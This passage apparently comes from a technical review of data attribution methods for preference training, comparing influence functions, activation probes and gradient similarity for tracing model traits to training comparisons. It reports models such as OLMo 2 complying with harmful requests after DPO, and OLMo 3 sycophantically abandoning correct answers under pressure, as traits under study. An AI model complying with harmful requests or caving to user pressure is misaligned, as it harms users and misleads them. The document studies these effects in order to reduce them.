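DPO avoids the missing step because it trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used this to test which comparisons are worth training on. They drew 5,000 training, 3,000 validation and 300 test comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, for five passes through the training comparisons.

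After each pass, they took the dot product of every training comparison's gradient with the average validation gradient. They split the comparisons into thirds by this score and continued training a separate copy of the model on each third.

| Third of the training data | Loss on test comparisons | Margin on test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Least aligned with the validation set | Rises | Falls below zero |
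| Middle | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Most aligned with the validation set | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The comparisons in the middle third by influence score trained the models best. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only comparisons that score between a lower and an upper cutoff.

They explain the result as overfitting to a validation set that imperfectly reflects human preferences. This seems incomplete, because the test comparisons come from the same dataset and presumably have the same imperfections. They also show mathematically that noise in the validation labels makes the top of the ranking less reliable. But if the observed and true scores are positively correlated, the top third should still have better true scores on average than the middle third.

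Step size may be a simpler explanation. An influence score predicts the effect of a small change in a training example's weight, and training on only one third of the data is a large change. Training on the most aligned third lowered the test loss at first, as the scores predict. Those comparisons have large gradients that point in similar directions, so continued training can push the model too far in those directions. Zhang and colleagues note that the middle third includes many comparisons the model already fits well. These comparisons have small gradients, so training on them may be a bit like using a lower learning rate. One could check this by continuing to train on the most aligned third with a lower learning rate, or by stopping all three runs after the same total change in the model's parameters.

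Extreme scores may still be useful for diagnosis, because a comparison could be one of the main causes of a length bias and yet make poor training data by itself. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these scores are mostly noise.

### Does the best data depend on the model?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a comparison depends on the model, so a comparison that helps one model may harm another. The formula gives some reason to expect this, since the score depends on the model's gradients and on how well the model already fits each comparison. The data they selected for different models overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. Ruling out randomness in training as a cause would also require measuring the overlap between two runs of the same model.

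Selection by GPT-4's ratings had uneven effects too. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its SFT version on UltraFeedback prompts from 77.6% to 80.6%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it lowered the win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 62.1% to 52.2%, though some of that difference could be chance because the benchmark has only 80 questions.

### Two substitutes that need no gradients

Scoring the 5,000 comparisons for Llama-3.2-1B took about ten hours. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two substitutes that need only forward passes. The first, the loss difference, uses a second copy of the model that has had extra training on the validation set:

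$$\text{LossDiff}(z) = \ell(z,\theta) - \ell(z,\theta_{\text{val}})$$

If that extra training were a single small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, then $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta\,q$, where $q$ is the average validation gradient. The loss difference would be approximately $\eta\,q^\top\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)$, which is proportional to the alignment score. The second copy actually trains for many steps, so the match is only approximate, with a correlation of 0.77 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

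The second substitute is the implicit reward margin, which had a correlation of 0.67 for Llama-3.2-1B early in training. At first this looks odd, because a larger margin lowers a comparison's weight in the influence formula. The first few steps of DPO explain it. All weights are equal at the start, so a step on the whole training set moves the model along the average of the gradient differences $d$. The margin of comparison $z$ is then

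$$m_z \approx \frac{\eta\beta^2}{2}\; d_z^\top \bar d_{\text{train}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{train}}$ is that average. The alignment score at the start is $\tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\,d_z^\top \bar d_{\text{val}}$. If the training and validation sets come from the same source, the two averages are similar, and so are the two rankings.

Later in training, the model memorizes individual labels, and the margins no longer reflect a shared direction. By the fifth pass, the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B had dropped to 0.06.

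The margin also can't be used to trace a particular trait, because it doesn't depend on a query. Its ranking is the same whether the developer is investigating length, sycophancy or another trait. The loss difference does depend on a query, so a developer could train the second copy on a few hundred comparisons with short chosen responses and look for training comparisons whose loss rises. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this use, but it would be a natural addition to Min and colleagues' length-bias experiments.

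Computing both substitutes for Llama-3.2-1B took five minutes, compared with ten hours for the gradients. The five minutes cover the forward passes but not training the second copy. The gradient computation also seems unusually slow, at about 4.4 seconds per training comparison. Min and colleagues computed and compressed LoRA gradients for a model with 8 billion parameters in 0.4 seconds per comparison. The real speedup is probably much smaller than 120 to 1.

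### Selection with the substitutes

Zhang and colleagues combined the two substitutes, keeping comparisons that fall in the middle range of both. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the selected 64% of the data raised the average win rate over four benchmarks from 77.8% to 86.6%, as judged by another language model. The method also did better than selecting data with a separate reward model, though sometimes only slightly (84.0% against 82.7% on UltraFeedback prompts).

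It is less clear that the gains come from approximating influence. For Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the comparisons selected by the combined rule and those selected by exact scores was 0.77 after one pass and 0.67 after five. Overlap is the number of shared comparisons divided by the size of the smaller selection. The margin alone had an overlap of 0.55 after five passes, when its correlation with the score was almost zero, so roughly that much overlap may be due to chance. The best evidence for the truncated function itself comes from Pythia-410M, which was small enough for data to be selected with exact scores. With that data, its win rate on UltraFeedback prompts rose from 75.3% to 85.4%, about as much as with the substitutes.

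The method also seemed robust to wrong validation labels, often still beating training on all the data when Zhang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of them. But selecting a symmetric middle range makes this an easy test. A selector that discards the top and bottom 10% of a ranking keeps the same comparisons when the ranking is reversed, so even flipping every validation label might produce a similar selection. The result gives little reassurance to someone looking for the comparisons behind a trait, because they need the correct end of the ranking.

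### A harmful behavior that nobody planted

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is closer to the problem of a developer investigating a finished model. It studies OLMo 2 7B, whose public release includes the versions from just before and just after DPO. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests that it had refused before, when users phrased them in a particular way. The change was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

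The training data contained 378,000 comparisons. Twenty language models had written the responses, and GPT-4o had graded them. The highest-graded response to each prompt became the chosen one, and another response, picked at random, became the rejected one.

The researchers ranked these comparisons in three ways. Their main method, an activation probe, uses the activations of the pre-DPO model. They found 150 prompts on which only the later model behaved harmfully. For each prompt, they averaged the activations over each model's response and subtracted the earlier model's average from the later model's. They then averaged these differences across the prompts to get one vector for the behavior. For each training comparison, they computed the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and ranked the comparisons by the cosine similarity of this difference to the behavior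 vector.

This method is closely related to gradient similarity. If a reward model scored a response by applying a linear layer to its average activations, the direction of that layer's gradient would depend only on the difference between the two responses' activations, as in Xie and colleagues' derivation. For such a model, the probe gives the same ranking as gradient cosine similarity. The probe ignores how the comparison would change the rest of the network.

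The gradient-based alternative was a version of LESS adapted to DPO. The researchers trained rank-128 LoRA matrices for four passes over a random 5% of the comparisons. They computed DPO gradients at several checkpoints, rescaled them as Adam does, and used random projection to compress each one to 8,192 numbers. The query used the same 150 prompts, with a harmful response marked as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. LESS doesn't use a Hessian, so the study doesn't show how EK-FAC or DataInf would have performed. For the third method, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses, and the researchers ranked comparisons by the difference.

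| Ranking method | Cost of scoring the training data |
|---|---|
| Activation probe | 12 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| LESS adapted to DPO | 128 GPU-hours, about $320 |
| Language-model judge | About $500 |

The probe's cost doesn't include finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers generated 400 responses to each of 8,000 candidates and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million. The judge, which didn't need the prompts, rated less than a quarter as many responses to rank the whole training set, so finding the prompts may have cost more than using the judge. The comparison between the probe and LESS is fairer because both used the same prompts.

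### Retraining OLMo 2

Goodfire tested the rankings by retraining and then measuring harmful responses to 120 prompts from real chatbot users. Removing the 30,000 comparisons that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced the rate of harmful responses by 63%. The probe beat LESS and the judge at this size, but both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the smallest number of comparisons. A developer who plans to read only the top of the list might therefore prefer LESS or the judge.

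Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the probe's top 30,000 comparisons worked better than removing those comparisons, with a reduction of 78%. The influence formula predicts this, because at a margin of zero swapping has twice the effect of removing, although an effect this large won't follow the formula exactly. Swapping also slightly lowered scores on a math test, and both swapping and removing made the model refuse a few more harmless requests.

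In the highest-ranked comparisons, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked comparisons had the opposite pattern. The data therefore trained the model both to comply and to refuse, and searching only for harmful prompts would have returned both kinds of comparison.

The researchers also traced the behavior to the models that wrote the responses. Dropping every comparison with a response from any of four suspect models reduced harmful responses by 84%. But this probably removed far more data than the other tests did. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of the comparisons would include at least one of the four. Each ranking method also produced a different set of four, so the result doesn't clearly show which models were responsible.

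### How far the OLMo 2 result extends

Later work found similar changes with other preference data. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* (2026) reports that DPO on two public datasets, Dolci and the Tulu 3 data, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values became stronger in OLMo 3 during SFT and weaker during DPO. They predicted changes in the model's values from activation differences in the DPO data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

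Refusal may be an unusually easy behavior to trace. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 single responses and studied seven behaviors, including refusal and a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a language-model judge. Removing the top 10% or 25% worked clearly better than removing the same number at random for refusal, but no better for most of the other behaviors.

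They suspect that the model had already learned many of these behaviors before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act like an assistant more consistently. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits. The experiment used SFT, so training on preference comparisons might give different results. Still, removing the flagged examples did little to reduce the model's habit of validating users' feelings, which is closer to sycophancy than refusal is.

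### Making an internal direction the query

Most queries so far have been losses or probabilities for particular responses. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead uses a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait. With $a_\theta(x)$ for the activations on a test input $x$, the query is $v^\top a_\theta(x)$, which measures how strongly the trait is active. In this report's sign convention, the score is

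$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big[v^\top a_\theta(x)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)$$

so a positive score means that extra weight on the training example makes the trait more active. The Hessian approximation is EK-FAC.

Concept Influence is meant to avoid matches based on incidental content. For one test response about revenge, ordinary influence functions highlighted training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence highlighted examples about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories, which were closer to the trait being studied.

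The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each an equal mix of ordinary examples and examples with a specific fault, such as bad medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and measured malice and sycophancy. Concept Influence reduced these traits more than ordinary influence functions did, with almost the same computation per query. But on ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, a simple probe did best. After training on the 5% of examples that the probe ranked safest, the model followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its malice score was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything. On faulty math solutions, which look very different from the test prompts, the probe sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

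All these experiments used SFT with the cross-entropy loss. Applying the method to DPO would require the gradients and Hessian of the DPO loss. The advantage over ordinary influence functions might also be smaller, because Min and colleagues average their sycophancy query over 171 comparisons, which should already cancel much of the incidental content that can distort a query based on a single response.

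## How well do the scores predict what retraining would do?

A developer could claim that the top-ranked comparisons visibly express the trait, that retraining without them would reduce it, or that they are the reason the model has it.

Planted labels and human readers test only whether the listed comparisons are related to the trait. Testing the prediction about retraining requires removing those comparisons, training again and measuring the trait. Even if removing them reduces the trait, the trait may also have other causes. Min and colleagues checked their scores by relabeling, which is weaker evidence about causes because reversed labels train the model against the trait whatever caused it.

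A ranking can pick out the right examples and still poorly predict the effect of retraining. Rosser and Lee tested this by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The examples were single responses, not comparisons between responses. A model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of test questions. For each of several selection methods, they then removed the 6,000 examples it selected from the full mixture and retrained.

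| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method, but the model trained without EK-FAC's picks gave twice as many misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, the difference between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be chance. The difference between EK-FAC and the activation method is too large to come from sampling the answers alone, although randomness in training might account for some of it.

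### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of how well scores predict retraining is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws many random subsets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a model on each. The influence method predicts the query for a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured results:

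$$\text{LDS} = \operatorname{rank\,corr}_j\Big(\sum_{z \in S_j} \mathcal{I}(z),\;\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(\hat\theta(S_j,\xi))\big]\Big)$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the randomness in training. Averaging over it requires several runs per subset. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, an LDS of 0.5 means the method's scores correctly predict, for about two in three pairs of subsets, which subset gives the lower query loss.

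The LDS takes far less compute than leave-one-out retraining, but it still takes a lot. For one such test, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the small language model GPT-2 (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). A thousand runs of Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO recipe, each on half the data, would take about 40,000 GPU-hours.

A good LDS also doesn't guarantee that removing the highest-scoring examples will have the predicted effect. In a random half, harmful and helpful examples mostly offset each other, whereas the top 10% all change the query in the same direction. With 10,000 comparisons and normally distributed scores, the formula predicts that removing the top 10% changes the query about 35 times as much as training on a typical random half. The approximation could be wrong for a change that large even if it is accurate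 for random halves.

### Where the assumptions fail for comparisons

Preference training violates the main assumptions behind the influence function.

Developers often train for only one pass through the comparisons. A comparison's effect then depends partly on when it was used in training, but the influence function formula uses only gradients from the final model.

If the model can rank every training comparison correctly, the margins keep growing while the gradients and curvatures shrink, and the damping constant starts to determine the order of the influence scores. Suppose comparisons A and B have margins of 3 and 6 and affect separate directions. In suitable units, each gradient is $1-p$ and the curvature in its direction is $p(1-p)$. The query gradient is twice as large in B's direction.

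| Damping | Size of A's score | Size of B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

B has the larger score with little damping and the smaller score with more damping, even though the data and the model are the same. The theory doesn't determine which damping constant is right.

The full Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions. Dividing by a curvature of −0.01 reverses the sign of the predicted effect along such a direction. Adding damping of 0.011 restores the sign but leaves a denominator of 0.001, which multiplies the effect by 1,000.

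The effects of removing many comparisons don't simply add up. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that, for small image classifiers, the error from treating the response as linear rose sharply as they removed more examples.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions give good estimates of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which differs from the effect of retraining that people usually ask about. Grosse and colleagues later adopted this more local effect, in which a penalty keeps the finished model's parameters and predictions close to their present values.

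For comparisons, the penalty on predictions has a simple form. Let $\theta^s$ be the finished model's parameters and $p_i^s$ the probability it gives to the labeler's choice in comparison $i$. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the Bregman divergence in the general definition works out to the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The new parameters minimize

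$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^s \,\|\, p_i(\theta)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term of the objective treats every pair as if a large panel had judged it and split exactly as the finished model predicts. At $\epsilon = 0$ the finished model minimizes the objective, even if training stopped early. Because the panel's labels match the model's probabilities, the reward-curvature contributions cancel and leave exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, a score that uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore exact for this objective when the change in weight is very small.

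Bae and colleagues tested this on several networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits. For each network, they deleted 20 training examples one at a time and correlated the influence estimates with the change in test loss, which they measured in three ways.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
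| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 could be chance, so most of the retraining results are indistinguishable from zero. But the PBRF results are clearly nonzero. The largest language model tested had only two layers, and its biggest source of mismatch was that training had stopped before reaching a minimum. This suggests that the scores may predict retraining poorly after a short DPO run.

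The PBRF gives the scores a meaning, but it doesn't predict what retraining would do. Suppose a reward model has memorized a mislabeled comparison and gives the wrong choice a probability of 0.99. When the PBRF deletes this comparison, it still pulls the model toward its original prediction of 0.99. The comparison's own terms then push its margin down with a slope of only $0.01/n$, so the predicted change is tiny. A model retrained without the comparison would never have memorized it and might well prefer the other response.

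The gap is harder to dismiss for groups of examples, which are what developers usually want to remove. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups, but it also evaluates its estimates against the PBRF instead of the original training objective.

### A direct test on a reward model

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* tested the scores by retraining a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on TL;DR, a public dataset of people's choices between two summaries. To save compute, they kept about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and discarded the original posts. Without the posts, the model could learn to score how well a summary reads but not whether it is accurate.

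The query was the average loss on 100 randomly chosen validation pairs, so the scores measured each comparison's general usefulness rather than its effect on a particular trait. The researchers removed the comparisons with the most harmful scores, retrained from the original checkpoint, and measured accuracy on 1,000 other pairs.

The best result was a 1.5% gain in accuracy over training on all the data, after removing 10% of the comparisons, but the gain was not statistically significant. If it is in percentage points, it amounts to 15 test pairs. If the two models also disagree on 20% of the test pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and reliably detecting a gain of this size would take roughly 7,000 test pairs. The 1.5% is also the best result from several removal sizes, which makes it more likely to be luck.

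Removing the most helpful comparisons had a larger effect. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the top 30% by gradient similarity, but only to about 56% when they removed the top 30% by influence score. The six-point difference is probably real, and it makes sense for such a short run. Three passes in batches of 124 come to only about 200 steps, at a low learning rate. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of a single training step, so it may describe this run better than the influence formula, which assumes the model reached a minimum.

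Gradient similarity did no better than random removal at finding harmful comparisons. The researchers suggest this is because it doesn't account for how surprising an error is. That doesn't seem right, because the gradient of a comparison already includes $1-p$, the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. The two methods also ranked mostly the same comparisons as the worst, so it's hard to see why removing them should have had different effects, and chance is a simpler explanation.

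The study may also have approximated the inverse Hessian poorly. The conjugate gradient method is designed for a fixed matrix, but the researchers estimated the matrix from a new batch of 20 comparisons at every step. Each batch could provide Gauss-Newton curvature in at most 20 of the 1.2 million trainable directions. Wang and colleagues note that the method tends to perform poorly with this kind of noise. The result is therefore weak evidence about influence functions in general.

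### Filtering comparisons during DPO

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, used gradients to filter comparisons while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with DPO. Their better-performing version skipped a comparison if its gradient had a negative dot product with the average gradient of the rest of its batch.

On clean data, the filter reached a final test accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 56.5% for a filter based on DPO's reward margin. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the training pairs by mismatching responses and flipping labels, the accuracies were 52.0% and 48.6%. Only the second difference was statistically significant over five runs.

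The experiment shows that gradient alignment can help when much of the data is wrong. But it doesn't test whether a score predicts the effect of removing a comparison, because the filter reselects comparisons at every step. The filter also treats the majority as correct, so if most comparisons in a batch reward length, it will tend to keep those and skip the rest.

### Better estimates on other losses

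Wang and colleagues improved estimates of the inverse Hessian for models trained with ordinary regression and classification losses. EK-FAC gives a quick approximation that further computation can't improve. An iterative method based on the Neumann series can approach the exact answer but may take thousands of steps. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up the iterations, so a few hundred are usually enough.

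ASTRA's influence scores reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 when the researchers averaged scores from several trained models. For one image classifier, the averaged scores reached 0.6, while EK-FAC scored 0.25. A better method of calculating influence can therefore make the scores much more accurate, even for neural networks that violate the assumptions behind influence functions.

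Much of the improvement came from directions with low curvature, and the LDS fell when Wang and colleagues left them out. Stopping the iterations early has a similar effect, because it adds implicit damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$ after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$. Low-curvature directions may be a problem for published preference scores, most of which use DataInf. A model that fits its comparisons confidently has low curvature in most directions, and DataInf can correct for only a few directions in each layer.

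Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They add noise during extra training steps to sample many slightly different versions of the finished model, then compute

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{Bayes}}(z) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell(z,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big)$$

over those versions. If the query loss tends to rise when the loss on $z$ falls, the score is positive and $z$ looks harmful. The same calculation would work for a reward model or DPO, since it needs only the loss on each comparison.

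On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this method matched EK-FAC's LDS, and both beat gradient similarity. It did worse than EK-FAC when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. The method still needs a constant that keeps the samples near the finished model. This constant plays the same role as damping, so a developer would have to check whether its value affects the ranking.

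*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes another approach, MAGIC, which differentiates the query through every training step with respect to each example's weight. MAGIC doesn't assume that the model reached a minimum, and it takes about as much compute for one query as training does. According to the paper, its predictions of the effect of removing data are near-perfect.

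The effects of retraining are harder to predict for long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22 when applying MAGIC to the full training run of a model with 86 million parameters. Over 100-step segments of a larger model's training, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99, whereas gradient similarity at a single checkpoint scored near zero. A single pass through 10,000 comparisons in batches of 128 takes about 80 steps, so MAGIC might work well for short DPO runs, which would be worth testing.

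### Removing examples and rewriting them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested EK-FAC scores on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on single responses, and the trait was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers took the highest-ranked 2.5% and the lowest-ranked 2.5% of the training examples, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order.

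Neither change worked reliably. The effects were often no better than for randomly chosen examples, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting the responses in the selected examples worked much better. Abstention rose when the new responses declined to answer and fell when they answered, and both effects were larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples. A second experiment, on refusing unsafe requests, showed a similar pattern. OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on the HarmBench safety test with the original data. Deleting examples from either end of the ranking lowered the score to 0.825, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the examples ranked most helpful to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631.

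The scores were useful for choosing where to intervene, even though they didn't predict what deletion would do. Part of the reason may be the same as for flipped labels. A response that the model already fits well has a small gradient, whereas a new response that contradicts what the model has learned has a large one. Experiments that swap or relabel comparisons can therefore succeed even if the scores predict the effect of removal poorly.

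The results for removal are mixed. In Goodfire's OLMo 2 experiment, removing comparisons did reduce harmful compliance, although an activation probe worked better than gradients for the largest removal.

### Finding the cause of a trait

OLMo 3's tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tested a suspected cause by removing up to 60,000 comparisons that an activation probe had flagged, while keeping as much else as possible the same. The removal made little difference.

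The researchers suspected that the effect came from which models had written the responses. In about half of the comparisons, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping all the chosen and rejected responses in that half produced a rate of 0.6%. The researchers also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of models. The log of the ratio between the paired models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

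Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the writers' sycophancy was the cause. But it explains much more than a list of suspicious comparisons could. The data contained no obvious examples of the behavior, and chosen responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones. Adding up influence scores by writer wouldn't have helped in this half of the data either, because every comparison had the same two writers.

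A subset of the training data may be enough to teach a model some traits. Rosser and Lee found that fine-tuning a model only on coding problems did not increase refusals, but refusals did increase when they added the 25% of the full dataset that a probe or a language-model judge had ranked highest for refusal. They also found that removing such examples reduced refusals. Together, these results are good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse.

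### Checks before acting on the scores

A user can start with checks that don't need retraining. The distribution of training margins shows whether the model has fitted nearly every label, which would make the scores depend heavily on damping. They can then recompute the scores with ten times the damping and with a tenth of it, and see how many of the top 1,000 comparisons stay on the list. Scores from a second model trained with a different random seed give a similar test. If the list changes a lot in either case, reading the top comparisons is unlikely to reveal why the model has the trait.

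The ranking also needs to beat simple baselines, such as the length check for length bias and a probe or language-model judge for sycophancy.

If the list passes, the user should retrain without the top comparisons and, in a separate run, without an equal number of random comparisons whose margins and length differences are similar to those of the top ones. Removing comparisons from the opposite end of the ranking should move the trait the other way. It helps to try more than one removal size and to write down the predicted change, $-\sum \mathcal{I}(z)/n$, before training.

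One run of each kind is rarely enough. If the expected effect equals the standard deviation between runs with different seeds, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 16 runs of each kind, and an effect twice as large requires four. Users without enough compute for this could run the experiment on a smaller model, though the scores may be more or less accurate on the full-sized one.

The final measurement should use prompts that were not used in the query, and for a chatbot it should include responses the model generates. A lower validation loss may only mean that the model has learned to prefer the validation set's style. Anyone who wants to correct the data by flipping labels should test that separately, because successfully removing examples doesn't show how large the effect of flipping will be.
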